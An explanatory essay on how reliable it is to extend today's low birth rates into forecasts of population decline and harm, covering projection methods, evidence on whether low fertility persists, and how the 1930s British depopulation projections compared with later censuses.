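# Extending falling birth rates into the distant future: how reliable is it as a forecast of harm?

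## What is being extended when someone forecasts population decline?

Population decline is a lasting fall in the number of people who live in a country, a region or the whole world. Wars, famines and epidemics have caused it many times. The decline that forecasters write about today comes from low birth rates. In more than half of all countries, women now have too few children on average for each generation to replace the one before it. Many writers predict harm from this, such as stagnant economies, failing pension systems or, in the very long run, a nearly empty world. They usually do so by carrying today's low birth rate forward for a century or more. The reliability of such a forecast depends a good deal on everything the forecaster carries forward, which includes more than the birth rate.

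In the central projection of the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), world population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 percent of the world's people. The UN normally revises these figures every two years, so a new edition was due in July 2026, but the Population Division's home page still listed none in early November, and the 2024 figures stand for now. The projections change between editions. The 2019 edition had population still growing in 2100, as Our World in Data noted in *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

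A world of 10.2 billion people in 2100 would still be populous. Alarm about population decline comes partly from projections for single countries. China may lose more than half its people by the end of the century, according to UN figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report. The alarm also comes from gloomier models, such as one by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in which world fertility may already be below replacement in 2026, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reported that August. A third source is what might happen after 2100, where the UN's tables stop.

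The UN calls its population numbers projections. A projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold, whereas a forecast states what its maker expects to happen. Readers regularly treat projections as forecasts, often without noticing, and then as warnings. In *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic*, the demographer Joseph Chamie (2026) accused many governments, including that of the United States, of failing to adapt to population decline and ageing, and warned of economic, fiscal and social consequences. Only part of such a warning is arithmetic.

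### What the birth rate measures

Most claims about low birth rates are about the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates for every age. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's births per 1,000 women at each age and dividing by 1,000. *Replacement fertility, what has it been and what does it mean?* (Smallwood and Chamberlain, 2005) sets out the calculation for England and Wales in 2001. There were 62.6 births per 1,000 women aged 20, 101.1 at age 30 and 16.9 at age 40, and the rates for all ages from 14 to 46 add up to 1.63 children per woman. This figure combines births to women of many different ages in one year, so it doesn't describe the lifetime births of any actual group of women.

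Cohort fertility is the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives. It describes real families, but nobody knows it for certain until those women are in their mid-forties.

The two measures part company when women change the age at which they have children. If women put off their births by a few years, fewer births fall in each calendar year, and the total fertility rate drops even if every woman ends up with as many children as her mother had. Smallwood and Chamberlain built a small model of this. They began with a population that exactly replaced itself and had 30 successive cohorts postpone their births without giving any of them up. The total fertility rate stayed below replacement for around 60 years. Anyone who had frozen the rate during those decades and run it forward would have found generations shrinking without end, in a population where every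 generation was in fact replacing itself. (The population did get smaller, by around 12 percent over a century, because later births spread the same number of people more thinly over time.)

Later childbearing lowers period fertility rates in real populations as well as in models. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2012), in *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, traced part of the fall in rich countries' rates to it. Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, compared period and cohort fertility in every country and found that swings in period fertility often had little effect on cohort fertility, and never a sudden one. But women cannot postpone births forever, so postponement is a poor explanation for a rate that stays low for several generations.

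The replacement rate is the fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself. It sits a little above two because about 105 boys arrive for every 100 girls, and because some girls die before they can have children of their own. Smallwood and Chamberlain give an approximation by the demographer Sardon:

replacement rate ≈ 1 ÷ (share of births that are girls × share of girls who survive to the average age of motherhood)

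If 48.8 percent of births are girls and nearly all of them survive to childbearing age, the replacement rate is just over 2.05 births per woman. In England and Wales it was 2.07 in 2003 but 2.30 in 1938, when more girls died young. If 80 percent of girls survived, it would be 2.56. Survival of about 93 percent gives 2.2, roughly the rate for the world as a whole, and 2.1 is the usual rounded figure for countries with low mortality.

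A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility rate falls below replacement. The rate in England and Wales fell below replacement in 1973, yet births exceeded deaths in every year but one over the following three decades, because large generations born earlier were still passing through their childbearing years. This is population momentum, the growth or decline already built into the present age structure, whatever birth rates do next. The UN Population Division expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 worldwide to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, and attributes 79 percent of population growth up to 2054, some 1.4 billion people, to the youth of today's population. Momentum can also cause decline. After decades of low fertility there are few young women left to become mothers, so births can keep falling even if each of them has more children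 than her own mother did.

### One step of a projection

Demographers put these pieces together with a cohort-component projection, which ages each group forward year by year and applies assumed birth, death and migration rates. The bookkeeping fits on one line:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

The UN's demographers project the population of 237 countries and areas separately for each sex and each single year of age. For example, at the 2001 birth and death rates for England and Wales, 37 of 100,000 women aged 30 die during the year, and 99,963 turn 31. The women have about 10,110 babies. About 4,930 are girls, and about 24 of those girls die before their first birthday. If the forecaster assumes that 500 more women of this age arrive from abroad than leave, the next year starts with 100,463 women aged 31. The forecaster repeats this for every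 other age and for men, adds up the babies, and uses the result as the starting population for the following year. After about fifteen years, the forecaster starts counting the baby girls as possible mothers.

Calculating future population from projected rates adds no error of its own if done correctly, so all the uncertainty is in the rates. In the methodology report for *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN's demographers call this technique "not a complete projection method on its own", because they must first project fertility, mortality and migration.

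The further ahead a projection reaches, the more it depends on those assumptions. The women who will turn 30 in 2055 are already alive. A projection to that year has to assume how many children they will have, but it needs few assumptions about the number of women, at least for the world as a whole. The women who will turn 30 in 2100 will be born around 2070, and most of their mothers are not alive yet either.

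### Holding a level and continuing a slope

Anyone forecasting population decline has to choose a future path for the birth rate. Extrapolation, which means continuing a past pattern, offers two simple ways to do this, and they give very different results. If a country has a total fertility rate of 1.4 that has lately been falling by 0.03 a year, a forecaster can hold the rate at 1.4 or assume that it keeps falling by 0.03 a year.

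If the forecaster extends a fall of 0.03 a year from a rate of 1.4 children per woman, the rate reaches zero in about 47 years and then becomes negative, which is impossible. Extending the percentage fall instead, about 2.1 percent a year, keeps the rate above zero. But after 47 years the rate would still be down to about 0.5, at which each generation would be a quarter the size of its parents'. The UN's demographers allow none of their simulated paths to go below 0.5.

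Holding the level looks much more cautious. This is the freeze-rate forecast, which keeps today's age-specific birth rates unchanged, so that the total fertility rate stays at 1.4. The number of births does not stay where it is, though. Since 1.4 is two thirds of 2.1, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after *n* generations the number of births is (1.4 ÷ 2.1)ⁿ of what it was. That comes to about 13 percent after five generations and under 2 percent after ten. With 30 years to a generation, births halve roughly every 51 years. Smallwood and Chamberlain call this a "reverse compound interest" effect, and as with ordinary compound interest, small differences in the rate matter enormously over a long run:

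| Fertility rate held constant | Size of each generation relative to the last | Births after 5 generations | Births after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 67% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1.62 | 77% | 27% | 7% |
| 1.85 | 88% | 53% | 28% |

The two lower rows use UN assumptions about long-run fertility. Up to its 2010 revision, the UN assumed that fertility would settle at 1.85. In the 2024 revision, the average long-run level is 1.62 across the 39 countries and areas where UN demographers judge that the great decline is over. This small change roughly halves the number of births five generations out.

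Total population falls more slowly than births at first, because of population momentum. Smallwood and Chamberlain projected the population of England and Wales with fertility held at its 2003 rate of 1.73 children per woman, no migration and no gains in life expectancy. The projected population was 77 percent of its starting size after 70 years and 63 percent after 100.

Extending the decline in birth rates produces an impossible number within a lifetime, which makes the error easy to see, but holding the rate constant never does. At a constant 1.4 children per woman, ten million births a year become about 173,000 after ten generations, which is arithmetically possible. Whether a country would keep the same birth rate for three hundred years depends on how people will live, which the calculation cannot show. Researchers do make projections over similar spans. In November 2026 the International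 Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, announced a study by Samir KC that follows 200 countries and territories to the year 2300 (*What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?*, 2026).

The UN's central projection also extends a past pattern, but a more complex one than a constant rate or a continued trend. While a country's fertility is still falling, the model slows the fall as the rate gets lower, as happened in countries where fertility fell earlier. After that, fertility moves towards a long-run level specific to the country and fluctuates around it. For countries with very low fertility, this often means a modest rise. The UN's demographers defend the rise by pointing to recoveries in many countries in Europe and East Asia, but they concede that such recoveries are not universal.

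### From a birth rate to a harm

Suppose the forecaster gets the birth rate right. That is still some way from a forecast of harm, which needs all of the following to be true:

1. Birth rates follow the assumed path.
2. The size and age structure of the population follow the path that the forecaster derives from those birth rates.
3. That change in the population lowers living standards or breaks institutions such as pension systems.
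4. Nobody responds well enough, along the way, to prevent it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. In the postponement model, holding the birth rate constant would have misled a forecaster from the start. In Austria, the population no longer moves with the birth rate. The country began 2026 with 9,215,956 people, 18,743 more than a year before, and according to Kurier the whole increase came from immigration. Migration cannot increase the world's population, but most forecasts of harm are about particular countries.

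Predictions of harm from population decline usually depend more on the population's age than its size. Pension systems come under strain when there are fewer workers for each retired person. The common measure is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people above a fixed age, usually 65, for each person of working age. Lasting low fertility raises this ratio, but a population can shrink without ending up older. In Smallwood and Chamberlain's postponement model, the total population was smaller after a century, but the shares of people under 16 and over 65 were almost exactly the same as at the start. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether the harm comes from the change in size, the change in age, or both, and how.

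The fixed age of 65 in that ratio also matters more than it seems. A forecaster who predicts that a pension system will fail in 2070 has extended a birth rate, and usually also a retirement age, a contribution level and a trend in output per worker. Parliaments and employers can change the last three. Frank Swiaczny, of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, told Kurier that education, selective immigration and productivity gains from, for example, automation and artificial intelligence could make up for part of the shortage of workers. The UN recommends longer working lives for those who can and want to work on.

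Chamie's warning depends most on the lack of an effective response to population decline. He observes that years of policies to encourage births have not returned fertility to replacement in the countries that tried them, and that governments resist the immigration that would ease the decline. This is a fair description on present evidence, but it is a claim about politics, which cohort-component projections cannot test. Governments' resistance to immigration in 2026 is also weak evidence that they will still resist it in 2076.

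A forecaster who was 80 percent sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, would be only about 41 percent sure of the harm. The 80 percent is illustrative, and for nearer dates it is probably too low for the demographic steps. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2060 is already past 30, and most of the people who will be of working age then have already been born. A forecast of a pension shortfall in 2060 therefore depends little on future birth rates, and the dispute is mainly over retirement ages, productivity and political will. A forecast of a nearly empty world in 2300 depends on the birth rate staying where it is for nine generations.

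## Why do some researchers expect low birth rates to last?

Some researchers expect low birth rates to last mainly because lifetime births have not recovered in countries where they fell to a low level. World fertility fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, and two thirds of people live in a country where it is below 2. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2026) looked for places where very low fertility had recovered, found none, and concluded that low fertility is likely to last for a long time. Researchers who agree that it may last can still disagree about the consequences. For example, the demographers Marois and Lutz (2026) titled their article *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*.

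### Lifetime births that fell and stayed low

Geruso and Spears rely on cohort fertility, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes, instead of the total fertility rate. The total fertility rate is an annual measure, so it can recover when women have births they had postponed, even if they end up with no more children than before.

Their figures come from the Human Fertility Database, a collection of official birth records. Their earlier working paper, *Childless or Child-fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025), covers women born between 1935 and 1979 in 34 countries, most of them rich. Cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries in the database, and no later generation in any of those countries has averaged as many as 2.1.

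Low birth rates have held steady in some countries and fallen further in others. Danish women born in 1959 had 1.88 children on average, and those born in 1979 had 1.91. For Japanese women born in the same years, the average fell from 1.87 to 1.48.

The United States complicates this argument. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20, which is above replacement. The country can't be among the 24, since a later generation passed 2.1, but if Geruso and Spears had set the threshold at 2.0 instead of 1.9, their count would have included a country that returned above replacement. They describe the United States as an outlier. Among the 18 other countries they compared over similar intervals, cohort fertility fell in 17 and rose by only 0.04 in Denmark. The American exception may also be ending. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College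 found that recent generations of American women are falling further behind earlier ones in the number of children they have had by the same ages. The gaps are so wide that its researchers find it hard to imagine these women catching up.

Annual rates outside the database are less clear-cut. In *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, researchers on the Global Burden of Disease Study, an international health statistics project, found 47 countries and territories where the total fertility rate had risen from a low point below replacement. The average rise was only 0.20 children per woman, but Georgia, Kazakhstan and Seychelles climbed back above replacement. Mongolia may be a fourth case. Its rate fell below 2 by 2005 and then rose steeply, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Normal*.

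None of these four countries is in Geruso and Spears's sample. So "no country has returned" holds for lifetime births in a group of mostly rich countries, but not for annual rates worldwide. The timing of births probably explains some of the difference. Researchers in an earlier round of the Global Burden of Disease project found rebounds much less common in cohort fertility than in annual rates (*Global age-sex-specific fertility, mortality, healthy life expectancy (HALE), and population estimates*).

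### Fewer mothers, and smaller families

Cohort fertility can fall because more women have no children or because mothers have fewer. In symbols:

cohort fertility = share of women who become mothers × average number of children per mother

In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears compared the most recent generation of women in 19 countries, born around 1976 on average, with women born twenty years earlier. Women's average number of children over their lifetimes fell by 0.25, from 2.01 to 1.77 (the figures differ slightly due to rounding). The share of women without children rose by 4.4 percentage points, to 14 percent, and the average among mothers fell from 2.23 to 2.06.

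They worked out how much of the fall comes from childlessness by multiplying the drop in the share of women who are mothers, 0.044, by the midpoint of the two family sizes, about 2.15. This gives 0.09 children, or 38 percent of the decline. Smaller families account for the other 62 percent.

Low birth rates could persist in some countries even if fewer women were childless. In 12 of 31 countries, mothers in the generation with the lowest fertility averaged fewer than 2.1 children. Even if every childless woman had had as many children as the average mother, that generation would not have replaced itself. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Latin America, where lifetime births fell between women born in the mid-1950s and those born in the mid-1970s, mainly because mothers had fewer children.

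The balance may have shifted since then. In *The Economics of Childlessness*, Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026) estimate how many women would never have a child if one year's first-birth rates lasted through their lives. They put the share at about a quarter in several Western countries and more than a third in Finland, Japan and Spain. Like the total fertility rate, this measure is distorted by postponement. It overstates how many women will never have a child when they are only putting off their first. But Baudin and colleagues argue that postponement increasingly ends in childlessness. If they are right, childlessness among women born in the 1980s and 1990s will add to the decline in a way that data on the older generations in the database could not show.

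### What governments have changed

Romania is the clearest example of why the choice between annual and lifetime figures matters. In 1966 its dictatorship issued Decree 770, which banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The total fertility rate nearly doubled the next year. Geruso and Spears compared Romania with Bulgaria, a communist neighbour whose annual rates were similar before and after the period of the decree. The decree had an enormous effect on annual rates alone.

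But a woman who had an unplanned child in 1968 could try to avoid a later birth and end up with as many children as she would have had anyway. Annual rates soon fell quickly, and the cohort fertility of Romanian women did not keep rising relative to Bulgaria's while the decree was in force. Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to raise births can change annual figures a great deal while barely changing lifetime averages. They add that a drop in annual births may have more effect on lifetime averages, since women who miss births early in life can find it harder to make them up later.

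Money has not obviously done better. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but its total fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, from 1.24 a decade earlier, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. (This doesn't tell us how low the rate would have gone without the incentives.)

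Geruso and Spears write that "history offers no examples" of a society that treated very low birth rates as a priority and then restored replacement-level fertility for good. They grant that governments have made only small efforts, so the econometric evidence can't show what a much larger reorganisation of work, care and status would do. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington, also lists the effect of universal, generous family support as unknown, and adds that most countries with generous support introduced it only after fertility had dropped. The failure of the policies tried so far is good evidence that a modest child allowance would not restore replacement-level fertility, but much weaker evidence about what societies might do in 2100, after decades of shrinking. Geruso and Spears answer that nothing obliges societies to attempt so much, even if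 birth rates keep setting new lows.

### A fall in nearly every country

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, use annual rates, but for nearly the whole world. They fitted a single-factor model to 236 countries and territories from 1950 onwards. Such a model splits each country's fertility record into a movement that all countries share and a part that belongs to the country alone. In outline:

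fertility in a country = (its sensitivity × the common component) + its own trend + short-term variation

The component of fertility that countries share peaked in 1978. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick attribute today's decline to the countries' own trends, of which 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. They were surprised to find the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. In 2025 the total fertility rate was about 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil, according to a Ukrainian report on the paper, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

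The 219 downward trends are weaker evidence of persistence than they appear. Many of these countries still have high fertility. Chad's rate was near 7 in 2021, and a fall there from 7 to 5 would be almost no evidence about whether a country that reaches 1.5 will stay at 1.5. The trends may also be less separate than the model makes them. A comment on the 1978 peak in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that birth control, arriving with lags, might explain the shared movement. But a model of this kind would not treat a cause that reached countries decades apart as a common movement. It could include the effect in each country's own trend, so that one worldwide change appears as 219 national ones.

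Part of *Terra Incognita* concerns current fertility, for which the evidence is firmer. After adjusting for recent birth statistics, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's total fertility rate in 2026 at no more than 2.19, compared with 2.23 in the UN's central projection and a world replacement rate of about 2.2. They warn against insisting on the exact year when fertility falls below replacement, because errors in the statistics can be larger than a gap of a few hundredths. In *Demographic Winter Is Coming*, an interview with The Pennsylvania Gazette, Fernández-Villaverde conceded that demographic data can be fragile but said that many UN estimates are probably too high.

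Recent birth counts support this view. Aris reports that 37 countries had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The UN had projected about 17.7 million births for those countries, perhaps an eighth of the world's total, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about the rest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue. That is close to the UN's low scenario, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053, and about three decades before the peak in its central projection.

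To explain why the decline might last, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick first consider smartphones and housing prices. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it, and that higher housing prices make owners richer but renters poorer. This leaves changing preferences and social norms, an explanation they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", arguing that in a society built around large organisations and formal credentials, people give up a lot to have a third child and little by having none.

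Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also point out that because children come in whole numbers, small changes in people's decisions can move the average a long way. If 100 women have 180 children between them, and 50 of the women have one child fewer, cohort fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. But if one child fewer for half of women is a small change, so is one child more, so the arithmetic explains why fertility can fall fast but not why it should stay down. For that, they rely on their claim that an economy has no corrective feedback that pushes fertility back to 2.1.

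### Why a constant level is enough

Geruso and Spears say that population decline would continue indefinitely if birth rates held below two, "even at some steady, unchanging level". The case for persistence therefore doesn't require birth rates to keep falling. Critics of long-range population forecasts often object, correctly, that no trend continues in a straight line forever. To answer this case, though, they have to explain why fertility would rise to replacement and stay there, not just why it would stop falling.

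Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's own guesses about future birth rates are also levels. They expect a small rebound as postponed births arrive, then little further increase unless society changes greatly. The table shows what their guesses would imply if the rates lasted, using a replacement rate of 2.1 and ignoring migration.

| Where | Fertility rate they expect | Size of each generation relative to the last | Births after 3 generations |
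|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | about 1.0 | 48% | 11% |
| Latin America | about 1.2 | 57% | 19% |
| Northern Europe | about 1.5 | 71% | 36% |
| Very religious societies | about 1.8 | 86% | 63% |

Some evidence suggests that fertility can settle below replacement. Malani and Jacob, at the University of Chicago, found that effective fertility, which counts surviving children instead of births, dropped below 2 in European countries after 1975 and then remained stable. This is evidence that birth rates will stop falling but populations will keep shrinking indefinitely. But *The demographic transition revisited*, a 2016 report for the Human Fertility Database, traced cohort fertility from the 19th century onwards and found that the long fall in births and deaths had not yet led to a stable equilibrium.

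Constant low fertility also takes a long time to shrink a population. Schoen (2018), in *The time to decline*, calculated how long it takes for a generation's living descendants to number fewer than the generation did at birth. If each generation is three quarters the size of the last and everyone lives to 85, it takes 150 years. So growth in a country with low fertility is not evidence that its fertility has recovered.

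The objection to extending trends in a straight line does apply to the date of the peak. The projected peak of 9 billion people around 2056 assumes that current trends continue, so if birth rates level off sooner, the peak will be later and higher. Assuming a constant birth rate for two centuries is also an extrapolation and needs its own justification.

Researchers who expect low birth rates to last usually argue that fertility doesn't naturally settle at replacement level. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) traces this idea to the overpopulation warnings of the 1960s to the 1980s, when some writers feared that nothing would stop fertility from staying too high. It argues that the failure of those warnings should caution today's pessimists but doesn't prove today's predictions wrong. If nothing holds fertility at 2.1, there's no reason to expect it to return there. But these researchers haven't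 identified anything that holds it at 1.5 either. Fertility could drift in either direction, which supports wide uncertainty about 2200 more than it supports a forecast of any particular level.

### A short record and a long conclusion

The lack of a return to replacement in 24 countries would be strong evidence that low birth rates last if each country were a separate trial. Even if each had a 12 percent chance of returning, there would be only about a one-in-twenty chance that none did. But these countries share a great deal, including contraception, longer education for women and much of their popular culture. Of the 19 countries in the comparison of generations twenty years apart, ten were under communist rule until around 1990, and the younger women in all ten were between about 11 and 22 years old when it collapsed. If the 24 countries amount to only five separate trials, even a 45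 percent chance of return would be about as likely to produce the same record.

The birth years 1935 to 1979 also span only about a generation and a half. Women born in 1935 had most of their children during the baby boom that followed the Second World War, the one large recovery in the modern record, so the sample begins after that recovery was under way. Geruso and Spears's projection runs about nine generations ahead, to 2300, when about 16 million babies would be born each year, down from 146 million at the peak. A country with a 10 percent chance of recovering in each generation would have a 61 percent chance of recovering at least once in nine. To change the global projection much, though, the recovery would also have to last, and most of the world would have to share it.

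Geruso and Spears reply that birth rates have been falling for as long as good records exist, which in some places is centuries. They are low or falling in secular and religious populations and in countries with large and small governments. A pattern that appears under such different conditions is less likely to depend on any one of them, so a spontaneous recovery in the next few decades looks unlikely. The pattern is weaker evidence about conditions that no society has yet lived through, such as a population that has been shrinking for a hundred years.

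Attitudes can also change faster than the long decline suggests. Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, cites Chinese surveys in which the share of young women who didn't want children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. That makes a recovery in China soon look less likely, but it also makes it risky to assume that preferences will stay constant for two hundred years.

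These researchers are more careful than many of the people who repeat their numbers. On whether fertility will recover, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write "We do not know", and they add that artificial intelligence or shifts in the composition of the population could change everything. Geruso and Spears reject a "certain, automatic reversal" but say that future birth rates remain uncertain, so a reversal is still possible. *Long-term population projections*, which Spears and Geruso wrote with colleagues, presents its projections as conditional statements about a world that follows certain stylised paths. It says that "no formal method could accurately predict" what people would do once the world's population had become small.

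## What became of the depopulation forecasts of the 1930s?

In the 1920s and 1930s, fertility fell below replacement in much of Europe and North America, and demographers calculated what would happen if it stayed there or kept falling. The best-known calculation ran for a hundred years, to 2035. Most of that century is now over, so comparing the calculation with what happened is the closest thing there is to a test of extending low birth rates far into the future.

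### Below replacement between the wars

By the 1920s more than half of Europe's people lived in a country where fertility was below replacement (Van Bavel 2008, *Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom*). Fertility had fallen below replacement in France, Germany and Sweden before 1930, and in England, Scotland, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and the United States by 1936 at the latest.

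Specialists tracked falling fertility with the net reproduction rate, which the demographer Robert Kuczynski did much to popularise. It is the average number of daughters per woman who would survive through their own childbearing years at a given year's birth and death rates. A rate of 1 means exact replacement. In 1930 the rate was 0.93 in France, 0.83 in Sweden and 0.81 in England and Wales. Births still exceeded deaths in England and Wales, but Kuczynski's readers understood that this excess came from population momentum and would run out.

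Historians now tend to blame the low birth rates of the period on the Depression and the threat of war, but the leading demographers of the time did not. In France, Adolphe Landry thought that couples had begun to choose how many children to have, and that nothing in such a system would bring the total back towards balance, so he thought it was impossible to say where the decline would stop. In Britain, Enid Charles blamed, among other things, the competing attractions of a richer life, and joked that couples who had to choose between a Ford and a baby usually took the Ford.

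Alexander Carr-Saunders, another British demographer, estimated in 1936 that reproduction in Britain was about 25 percent below replacement, and would be about 50 percent below if parents had only the children they wanted. He expected the rate to fall because someone might invent a perfect contraceptive any day, and thought Britain might have fewer than a quarter as many people within a century.

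### From 40 million to 4 million

In March 1937 the Population Investigation Committee, a British research group whose members included the biologist Julian Huxley, circulated a much more drastic projection. If recent trends in fertility and mortality continued, the population would peak at 40,655,000 in 1940 and fall to 4,426,000 by 2035, according to *British Population* (1937) in New Zealand's Dominion. That July, *Declining Population* (1937) in the Waikato Times gave the projected figures for the years in between and described dying towns and almost silent industry. The table compares these projections with later counts for England and Wales.

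| Year | Projected population (millions) | Nearest count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 40.7 | 40.7 (1939 register) |
| 1960 | 37.4 | 46.1 (1961 census) |
| 1980 | 28.8 | 49.2 (1981 census) |
| 2000 | 17.7 | 52.0 (2001 census) |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 59.6 (2021 census) |
| 2035 | 4.4 | |

The first row is almost exact. When war broke out in 1939, officials registered the civilian population for identity cards and rationing. They counted 40,651,706 people in England and Wales, according to the *Statistical Notes* on the website Vision of Britain, which is within 4,000 of the projected peak. This match was no evidence about the later rows, because nearly everyone who would be alive in 1940 had already been born when the forecasters made the projection. The projection implied a population of 12 or 13 million by 2010, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that there were 55.2 million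 people that year.

The committee's figures came from the most extreme of several variants that Enid Charles had worked out. It assumed that the birth rate would keep falling, so the projected population shrank at an increasing rate, by about 0.4 percent a year between 1940 and 1960, 2.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, and 4.2 percent a year after 2020. At that last rate, a population would lose more than 70 percent of its people in thirty years. Charles's other variants held the rates constant and gave populations ranging from about 19 million to 33.6 million. All the variants began from the same 40.6 million people in 1935, so the nearly eightfold difference between the highest and lowest results came from the choice of what to extend.

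Holding rates constant produced a much smaller error than extending their decline, but the error was still large. The highest of these variants for 2035 is 26 million below the 2021 census count.

Officials of the time were more careful. The General Report on the 1931 census, which Vision of Britain reproduces as *Population*, includes a "purely mechanical computation" that assumes no migration and fertility fixed at its 1933 to 1935 level. On those assumptions, the population would peak at about 41 million around 1951 and then slowly decline. The report cautions that the birth rate, though very low, had not been proved to have reached bottom, and that it was reasonably probable that the rate would rise enough to prevent the decline. It adds that nobody could forecast the birth rate with any confidence until people's control over births was complete and steady.

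Ministers were also sceptical of such forecasts at first. In May 1935 an MP asked what the population would be in thirty years if the birth rate kept changing at the pace of the previous thirty. The government refused to answer, and the figures in Hansard (1935), the record of parliamentary debates, show why. The rate had fallen from 28.0 births per 1,000 people in 1904 to 14.8 in 1934, and the same fall again would have left 1.6 per 1,000 in 1964. Another MP asked the Minister of Health to confirm an estimate that the number of children under 15 would drop from 8.8 million in 1936 to 3.4 million in 1976. The minister replied, in Hansard's *Child population*, that such estimates expressed "a particular choice of assumptions", and that other assumptions, no less credible, would give substantially higher figures.

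That caution soon disappeared from public debate. In February 1937 the House of Commons debated a motion that falling population might endanger the Empire and the economy (Hansard, 1937). When Sir Kingsley Wood, the Minister of Health, introduced a bill to collect better birth statistics, the American magazine Time attributed to him the claim that the population would drop from 44 million to 5 million in a hundred years, without the qualification "assuming that recent trends continue".

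### What Keynes and Hansen built on the trend

John Maynard Keynes lectured on population decline to the Eugenics Society on 16 February 1937 and published the lecture as *Some economic consequences of a declining population* (1937). He usually stressed how little anyone can know about the future, but he made an exception for population, where he said "we in fact have a considerable power of seeing into the future" because births and deaths take so long to affect the total. He thought it virtually certain that steep growth would give way "in a very short time" to a stationary or declining level.

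The lag that Keynes relied on is real, but in 1937 he could use it to predict only how many women would be having children in the 1950s. The number of children each woman had changed. The *Statistical Notes* to the 1951 census report, also on Vision of Britain, responded to all the talk of decline by pointing out that the population was still growing, that its growth rate had changed little in forty years, and that there was no sign of tapering off.

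Keynes argued in the lecture that a smaller population needs fewer houses and machines, so he expected the demand for capital to weaken and unemployment to follow unless interest rates fell and incomes became more equal. With those two changes, he thought a declining population could bring a higher standard of living. An editorial in The Spectator, *Population and Prosperity* (1937), remarked on his optimism.

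The American economist Alvin Hansen was gloomier. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), he noted that the United States had added 16 million people in the 1920s and only half as many in the 1930s. The best forecasts, he said, put the increase in the 1940s at a third. His argument ran roughly as follows:

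1. An economy reaches full employment only if businesses invest enough to fill the gap between what it could produce and what people consume.
2. Opportunities to invest come from inventions, from new territory and from a growing population.
3. Capital had grown about as fast as output, and more than half of the growth in American output came from a growing labour force. So population growth had been responsible for about 60 percent of new capital in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and about 40 percent in western Europe.
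4. The frontier had closed and population growth was ending, which left only technology.

Hansen warned that slower population growth could bring secular stagnation, meaning weak recoveries, long depressions and lasting unemployment. He did not think this inevitable, and discussed tax relief and public investment as remedies. His forecast of a third of 16 million implied an increase of a little over 5 million, but the censuses show that the population grew by about 19 million between 1940 and 1950. Backhouse and Boianovsky, in *Secular stagnation*, found that economists used the term increasingly until 1950 and then gradually dropped it.

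I would be wary of counting this as a second failed forecast on this evidence alone, because the expected cause of the stagnation never occurred.

 

The population forecast was wrong, but this leaves the supposed link between population growth and investment more or less untested. O'Rourke (2016), in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, judges that the argument made sense in the conditions of its time.

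### The baby boom

Birth rates were already starting to rise while newspapers were reporting these forecasts. Britain's total fertility rate fell to 1.79 in 1935 and then began to climb. *Understanding the Baby Boom* (Works in Progress, 2023) explains that the rise began years before the war in Britain, the United States, Sweden and France, although many people attribute the boom to returning soldiers. In neutral Ireland and Switzerland the rise began in 1940. Lifetime family size also rose, so couples were not just catching up on postponed births. In the United Kingdom, women born in the mid-1930s had nearly 2.5 children on average, according to the ONS.

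The projection to 2035 depended above all on how many children the babies of 1935 would have. The women in that group, born when the interwar birth rate was at its lowest, had larger families than any generation since.

Demographers were slow to accept that the trend in birth rates had changed. In 1942 the American demographer Dudley Kirk described the rise as a temporary reaction to better economic conditions. *Population of England*, a November 1945 article in the Wanganui Chronicle, reported a statistical summary projecting that England and Wales would have perhaps 14 million people within a hundred years unless the interwar trends reversed. Van Bavel notes that even around 1950 most experts expected birth rates to return to their low pre-war levels.

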